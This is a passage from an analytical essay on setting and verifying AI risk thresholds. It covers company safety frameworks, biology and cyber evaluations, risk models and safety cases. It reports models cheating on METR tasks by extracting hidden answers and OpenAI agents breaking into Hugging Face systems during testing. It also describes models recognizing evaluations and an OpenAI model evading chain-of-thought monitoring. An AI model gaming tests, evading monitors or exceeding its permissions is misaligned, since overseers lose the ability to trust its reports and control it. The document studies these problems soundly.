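Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety framework with cut-offs of this kind. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared: Anthropic's from April 2026, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using the model.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
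|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using biological or chemical weapons | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Biology, upper level | Significant help for expert-backed teams in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
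| Cyber | None | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. "Critical": does this without people against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets |
| Automated AI research | AI progress at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

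The wordings may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework.

The companies agree most closely on the lower level in biology, where all three describe help for someone without much expertise, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a model could count as a large improvement and still add little to what people can find today.

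In cyber, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's and stay below Google DeepMind's without either company making a mistake. Anthropic had postponed a decision on cyber in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-5.5 "High" in cyber and introduced the safeguards that go with the rating. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack and, in the judgment of Anterola and colleagues, also met OpenAI's definition. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require any precautions, though Anthropic could still choose to take them.

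Outsiders also have trouble checking companies' conclusions, which often rely on internal tests that nobody else can repeat. Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a biology threshold, and leaves this to the report that accompanies each model. In the report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that it was hard to be confident about the lower threshold. The upper threshold is significant help towards novel weapons, and the company wrote that "many models already" provide this if the wording is read literally. It rejected that reading as a poor match for the risk it had in mind and expected to revise the wording. An outside auditor would struggle to apply the upper threshold because the company doesn't take its wording literally.

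The problem extends beyond these three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Some of the assessors had helped devise the scheme behind the criteria, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a different group might have scored the frameworks more generously. But readers can easily confirm from the frameworks themselves that the definitions are missing.

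### Whether AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

A better test of biological uplift is to give people laboratory work and see whether AI helps them do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The volunteers worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

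Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the work. In the core sequence, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI had an effect. The researchers had sized the trial expecting about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, it would have needed a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

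Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success about a quarter less likely.

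So the trial makes a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but a legislator who had set the line at a doubling would still not know whether the models crossed it. It is also unclear how well the result applies to a real attacker today. An attacker would face the added difficulty of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the volunteers did not have to do. On the other hand, 40 percent of the volunteers with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who are better at using AI might gain more from it, and developers have released much stronger models since.

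Anterola and colleagues concluded that they couldn't yet propose a working common threshold for biology, but they describe the one they would like. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and computer simulations would combine the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by an agreed factor, perhaps two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The increase would have to come from acquisition, preparation and delivery, since models already help with planning about as much as they can. Nobody has produced these estimates, and nobody could check them against experience, because there have been practically no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times.

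### Whether AI can speed up AI research

Progress in AI research is easier to measure because most of it happens on computers. METR, the independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Longer horizons suggest that a model could take over more of a researcher's job. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into trouble because the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

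| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

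More data of the same kind would not fully resolve this, because people partly disagree about what the test is for. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do should count cheating as failure. But cheating may alarm people worried about loss of control more than honest work does, since it shows the model getting around restrictions. Even so, stealing the answer to a task doesn't prove that the model could have solved it. The test was also running short of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

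METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. That judgment may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, and another team would need the same private information to check it. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

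Anterola and colleagues look at how fast a company's models improve rather than at what one model can do. Their common threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, which they derive by comparing Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's. A year at double speed produces 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress, which is also 12 extra. Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit this threshold.

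To apply the threshold, they use an index that combines many test scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, and a Claude model released 134 days earlier had scored 145. That is a rate of

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

against about 16.4 points a year for earlier Claude models. The ratio is 2.66, well below five.

The calculation is simple, and outsiders can repeat it. But the two companies' wordings are equivalent only over the periods chosen. A company that kept up a ratio of 2.66 for a year would gain about 20 extra months of progress and meet the speed condition in Anthropic's policy, yet never reach the common threshold. The ratio also doesn't show whether automation or more computing power caused the faster progress, and a company could lower it by delaying a release. If a company did that, Anterola and colleagues write, external auditors might have to examine models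 to find out in time how capable they are.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a different common measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better prediction. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's data. Pachocki linked scores below 0.8 to new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expected more abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a limit and keep their models' scores above it until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

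Perplexity is closer than a test score to the physical quantities that arms inspectors use, because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, and other developers have different data. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't directly correspond to performance on particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer while its perplexity stays the same. The measure might be precise inside one company, but nobody has shown that it reliably measures danger across the industry.

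### A simulated attack on a company network

The clearest results come from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and gives each model a foothold inside it. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

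| Model | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower," in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before.

This evidence is easier to interpret than the biology trial's. The model does all the work itself, so the result doesn't depend on how well a volunteer uses it. Evaluators can easily tell whether the model has taken over the network, and they can repeat the test on the next model.

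OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, while AISI found three, a difference that chance could easily produce. With ten attempts, the exact 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 65 percent for three successes and from 26 to 88 percent for six. The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that a result for one version of a model may not hold for others sold under the same name. Epoch AI traced some of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people testing different versions. Some tests were also too easy for both models to reveal a real gap between them.

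A more important limit is that nobody defends the simulated network. A model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is about hardened targets, so even ten successes out of ten would not show that a model had reached it. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations.

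Anterola and colleagues propose setting the lowest common cyber threshold at any complete takeover of "The Last Ones," with the number of attempts, the software and the 100-million-token budget fixed in advance. No model before 2026 had managed one, and they think a threshold of any success is easier to defend than an arbitrary figure such as 5 percent. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into hardened systems.

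They also want to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they specify, this has no effect, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. Consider a model that succeeds one time in twenty. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

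If a few attempts give a laboratory a 40% chance of detecting a model's dangerous capability, two laboratories testing the model separately would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48). With 100 attempts each, both would almost certainly detect it, but they would then disagree about models that succeed roughly once in a hundred attempts. Fixing the number of attempts makes the procedure clear but doesn't ensure that two competent assessors agree on a borderline model.

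The test's link to harm is weaker still. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open commercial access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, though they stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. Their method gives nearly $50 billion even for a model that never takes over the network, because phishing and other low-skill crimes account for most of the total. If only vetted customers can use a model like Mythos Preview, the estimate falls to about $0.3 billion. If these estimates are even roughly right, who can use a model matters far more than whether it passes this test. The proposed threshold marks a real change in what models can do, but nobody has shown that models become too dangerous to release at that point.

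### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level in cyber. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

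Developers had used the same reasoning in biology. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had "High" capability in biology but applied the "High" safeguards.

They do this partly because proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. One success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators asked in the wrong way. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the tasks they had thought of.

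The consequences of wrongly omitting safeguards also differ from those of wrongly adding them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. If OpenAI had waited for proof that its model was "Critical", it would have continued developing a possibly "Critical" model without those safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. For a company that fears a large-scale attack, interrupting some legitimate work is probably the less harmful mistake.

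Such a verdict specifies what the developer must do next, but it describes the model much less precisely, because it depends on how good the tests are and how much doubt the developer will accept. Two competent teams could see the same results and disagree about whether they rule out danger. A company with poor tests might rule out very little, or it might see no sign of danger and declare the model safe.

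*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of caution. It calls for thresholds that are "good, not perfect," with a margin of safety, and warns that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a wide range instead of a clear line. A law could call that range "cannot rule out," require further tests and tighter security for models inside it, and keep the strictest measures for models clearly above it.

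This works best if models don't stay in the uncertain range for long. Astra left it after 25 days. In biology, Anthropic was still treating its models as having provisionally crossed the lower threshold in April 2026, almost a year after Claude Opus 4. If every new frontier model falls in the range, it no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from the rest.

Unlike biologists, cyber evaluators can safely test a dangerous capability directly, by letting a model look for flaws in real software. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical." CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model had also helped to develop working attacks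 on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, and outsiders have confirmed part of it. But the "Critical" definition that OpenAI applied to Astra requires a model to find and exploit flaws without human intervention, or to carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. To confirm the rating, an outside evaluator would still need to know how much of the work OpenAI's researchers had done.

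## Estimating misalignment and the overall probability of catastrophe

Even if evaluators knew exactly how much of this hacking GPT-6 Cyber could do alone, they would not know how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe. A skilled model does damage only if someone directs it at a target or it picks one itself, and nothing stops the attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

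Tendencies, safeguards and outside defences matter as well. For loss of control, a rough estimate of the number of catastrophes to expect in a year is

n × t × c × s × w

where n is the number of tasks that give a model an opportunity to do serious harm, t is the chance that it tries, c is the chance that it has the skill to succeed, s is the chance that the developer's safeguards miss the attempt, and w is the chance that outside defences fail too. Suppose that a model has a million such tasks a year and tries to do harm in one out of 10,000. It has the skill to succeed in one attempt in ten, and the safeguards and the outside defences each miss one in a hundred. Then

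10⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one catastrophe every thousand years on average. These figures are invented. But if a second, equally skilled model tried a hundred times as often, the estimate would rise to one every ten years. For misuse, t describes the people who use the model, and no test of the model alone can measure it.

### Capability and tendency

A single success shows that a system has a capability, but measuring a tendency means estimating how often the system does something in the situations it actually encounters. Evaluators have to test the model in roughly the form its users will get, because elicitation would change that frequency. They can also search for situations that provoke bad behaviour, but finding one shows that the behaviour is possible and gives little evidence of how common it is.

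Researchers usually call a harmful tendency of this kind misalignment. Two longtime critics of environmental alarm argued in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that the concept is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions (to make a bioweapon, say) and when it doesn't, and because nobody agrees on whose wishes a model should serve. This is a fair complaint about the word, but evaluators can partly avoid the problem by measuring something narrower, such as how often a model exceeds the permissions its user gave it. A legislature would then have to decide which behaviours count, and the boundary would depend on which ones it chose.

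### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose that evaluators give a model 1,000 independent trials and it behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the evaluators can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails no more than about 0.3 percent of the time. The true rate may be zero. But a popular model may act millions of times a day, and at 0.3 percent it would fail about 3,000 times in every million actions. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure. In the invented example above, using 0.3 percent instead of the assumed one in 10,000 would multiply the risk by 30, to about 3 percent a year.

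Real tests are usually weaker than this, because the trials aren't independent. If evaluators write 20 scenarios and make 50 slight variations of each, the 1,000 trials may give little more information than 20 independent ones, for which the upper limit is about 14 percent.

A harmful tendency may also depend on a rare trigger. A model might behave perfectly except in one kind of situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the model then handled a million tasks on its first day of use, the situation would come up about 100 times. Every copy has the same parameters, so the failures would probably be similar, and several could happen at once.

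The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built for long tasks, that failed during use by employees in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model before restoring limited access. It found that better results on the new tests went with safer behaviour in use, and concluded that tests should match the kind and length of task a model will actually do. This is encouraging for common, minor failures, because developers can learn from the first few, but they can't safely learn about catastrophic failures that way.

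An essay in Breakthrough Journal draws the opposite lesson from the gap between tests and use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The essay points out that OpenAI had switched off its usual commercial safeguards, set the agents impossible tasks and confined them poorly, and that earlier training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. It argues that every high-profile incident has come from conditions designed to test a model's limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Because test conditions differ from ordinary use, these incidents are a poor guide to how often a commercial model misbehaves, but so is good behaviour in tests. The failures that OpenAI's employees encountered also happened during ordinary work.

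### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Its test results may then misrepresent how it usually behaves, just as speed camera readings underestimate how fast people drive if drivers slow down near the cameras.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run at OpenAI. This was a single run, and a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would have anyway. But the figure excludes any awareness that the model didn't write down.

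Models are unlikely to recognize tests at random. A staged opportunity to sabotage a laboratory probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so a model may most easily recognize the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. If a model recognized 20.6 percent of tests at random and behaved perfectly in those, evaluators would underestimate its failure rate by about a fifth, which they could correct for. But if it recognized all the tests that matter most and no others, the results of those tests would be worthless, even though its overall recognition rate could be low.

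Newer work has concentrated on measuring this ability properly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled records of current safety tests and of real use, and examined how reliably models can tell them apart. Leading models often can, but the results depended heavily on method. The choice of model used to produce the real-use records accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in the measurements and could change the models' ranking. A question that worked well for drawing out one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and researchers don't yet have an agreed scale for interpreting the 20.6 percent figure.

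OpenAI has since recommended that developers track whether models recognize when they are being tested and set "blocking thresholds" for that recognition, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Recognition would need to be measured in a fixed way, or a developer could meet the threshold by changing the questions.

### Monitoring what a model writes

Developers also monitor models while they work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a separate program can read it for signs of cheating or sabotage. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If it is high, a developer can catch a rare failure that no test provoked.

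It fell with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The lower flag rate alone doesn't show that Astra misbehaves less, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often monitoring catches it. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitoring caught 80 of them. If monitoring caught Astra 40 times, Astra might have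 misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with half the detection rate.

OpenAI has some grounds for the more favourable reading. Its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, its monitors have access to actions as well as reasoning, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests. But without the detection rate under ordinary conditions, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now," The Stack reported.

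OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. At that stage, the company relies heavily on isolating and monitoring models, and it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Extra layers help less if one weakness defeats several of them. Developers therefore need to know how often safeguards fail together, which is harder to measure than how often each fails alone.

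In October 2026, the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

### What interpretability would have to show

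Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model rather than what the model writes, might eventually offer another way to look for harmful tendencies. If researchers could find the mechanism behind a tendency, they wouldn't have to wait for it to appear in one task out of 10,000.

To support a legal boundary, researchers would have to show that their method finds nearly all dangerous models and rarely flags a safe one. They could train some models with known flaws and ask a separate team to identify which ones are flawed. To show that the method misses fewer than 1 percent, the team would have to examine about 300 flawed models and catch every one. Even so, this test would cover only planted flaws, and flaws that arise by accident in training may look different inside the model.

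The method would also have to work on new models and keep working after developers had learned what the inspectors were looking for. Otherwise, training might remove the visible sign without removing the underlying tendency. Most importantly, researchers would have to know that the method detects deception when it is present, or finding none would not be reassuring.

Current work aims for much less than certifying that a finished model has no harmful tendency. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let several outside groups, including the interpretability firm Goodfire, work inside the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main objective is to monitor and debug training runs, which could help developers notice a problem early.

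### How a risk model works

Even when each part of the risk is uncertain, researchers can try to combine what they know. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve, estimated the probability of each, and calculated the probability of the whole accident.

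Jackson and colleagues, who include Malcolm Murray, describe a method for estimating risk from AI that Murray and others published in 2025. It begins with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The modellers then estimate how often such attacks happen, the probability of each step and the harm if the attack succeeds, first without AI and then with it. Experts look at a model's test scores and judge how much the model would change each estimate.

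Take an invented case in which 20 criminal groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year. An attack has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success once the previous ones have worked, and a successful attack causes $40 million of damage. The expected loss is

20 × 5 × 0.5⁴ × $40 million = $250 million a year

If AI raises the chance at each step modestly, to 60 percent, the loss roughly doubles to about $518 million (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

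The experts won't agree on exactly 60 percent, so the modellers ask them for ranges. A computer then draws a value for each step from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses. If the true chance at each step could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, the annual loss in this example could range from about $102 million to $1.6 billion.

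The spread also depends on whether errors go together. Suppose that the chance at each step is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent. If the steps are independent, the expected loss is still $518 million. But if one unknown fact about the AI model determines all four, so that they are all high or all low, the average chance that an attack succeeds is

(0.4⁴ + 0.8⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.22

and the expected loss is about $870 million. The experts' estimate for each step hasn't changed. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the connections is laborious, since five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten have 45.

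An expected loss is also different from the chance of a catastrophe. No single attack in the example comes near the $1 billion in California's definition, even in a year when total losses exceed it. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, modellers would need to know how harm varies from one attack to the next, including rare attacks much worse than any on record.

### Problems the modellers have not solved

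Several people who build such models helped write the workshop paper, which makes its list of gaps more convincing. One gap is that test scores don't provide the probabilities and losses a risk model needs, so experts estimate these using their judgment. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some modellers have used language models to simulate experts. In some studies, the answers correlated well with those of human experts, but the workshop paper warns that this approach is circular, because the simulated experts are built on the same technology as the systems whose risk they estimate.

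Records of past incidents are of limited help. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't note whether AI played a part. As more criminals use AI, attacks made without it will also become harder to find, and modellers will lose the baseline they need to calculate what AI adds.

The models also leave out scenarios. Nobody has an objective rule for when a set of scenarios is complete, and a model that misses some will tend to underestimate the total risk. Several participants therefore thought that many existing methods produce a lower bound. A lower bound helps identify the most important routes to harm, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. The problem is worst for loss of control, which has no historical examples and no shared catalogue of steps like the one security specialists use for cyberattacks. Most models also describe risk at a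 single point in time, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

The deepest problem with AI risk models is validating them. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop's participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested partial checks, such as testing whether the final answer changes much when an uncertain input does, or comparing one estimated step with the result of a controlled trial. A trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory could provide that comparison, although its wide interval shows that a single study may leave much uncertainty. A model that passed all these checks would be consistent but could still be wrong.

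### Whether the numbers mean anything

Writers in Breakthrough Journal who are sceptical of estimates of the probability of doom warn against "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk." Their long experience of environmental debates taught them to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind such claims. Their example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. Whether or not RAND's conclusions are right, the example shows how an assumption can decide the result before any calculation.

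The invented cyberattack example has the same weakness. Changing one assumption about correlation adds $350 million to the $518 million estimate, so the figure is less precise than it looks. A single percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on many more such assumptions, and people who quote it rarely list them.

The essay still accepts that people could use AI to do terrible damage, and it asks for close attention to the actual pathways. A good risk model requires this attention because modelers have to write down every step. Jackson and colleagues argue that the exercise is useful even before anyone adds numbers, since it exposes gaps in the evidence. They see its aim as helping people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not predicting the future perfectly.

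Governments can hardly avoid making some estimate of the risk. A government that allows a model's release has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure. How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. On these figures alone, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. Experts whose estimates run from 1 to 20 percent disagree by a factor of 20, but they should all support the precaution. If their estimates run from 0.001 to 1 percent, they fall on both sides of the threshold and don't determine whether the precaution is worth taking.

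Two rough models may also give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most effective. That is enough for a developer choosing between safeguards, but not for setting a legal threshold, which depends on the absolute level of risk. If one model puts a system just above the threshold and another puts it far below, an official can't determine from the shared ranking whether the law applies.

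### Safety cases

A developer could instead make a safety case for a particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so that a reviewer can see where the argument might fail.

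*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of whose authors worked at the Center for AI Policy, sets out four kinds of argument that a system is safe. A developer can claim that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with present tests, but developers can no longer claim it once models become capable enough. OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber abilities after rating it "Critical." It has to rely on control or trustworthiness, and those arguments depend on the failure rates and tendencies that researchers measure least well.

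A good safety case can show which evidence addresses each known danger of a system and which findings would overturn the conclusion, but not that every danger has been identified. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihood, and suggest including risk models in the evidence. Anthropic has written that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that the ideal conclusion would be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A safety case also applies only to the stated system and setting, so a new version of the model or access to new tools may require a new case.

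On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express noted, they apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model that passed would still need a separate assessment before use. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process.

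Apollo Research is testing part of such an argument inside OpenAI, with six people over four months. According to thezvi, it will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluation awareness weakens the second claim, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. The third depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is evidence of good behaviour only if someone would have noticed them. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

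## Whether the answers can come in time

The third premise is that researchers will find the boundary before systems that pose catastrophic risk are in use. OpenAI may replace the models Apollo Research is studying before Apollo finishes, and legislators may have little use for a correct answer about the older models.

### Four lengths of time

Research can supply a boundary in time only if

F + R + C < D

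F is the time until researchers have a finding precise enough to put in a rule. R is the further time until the rule binds anyone, C is the time companies then need to comply, and D is the time from today until a dangerous system is in use.

Nobody knows the value of F, R, C or D. F depends on discoveries that researchers have not made. R depends on politics. C depends on what the rule requires, since a company can write a report faster than it can rebuild its security. In May 2025, Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, guessed that R and C together would take almost two and a half years for a bill that already had massive support, and he called this estimate optimistic. D varies by kind of harm, so each kind has its own deadline.

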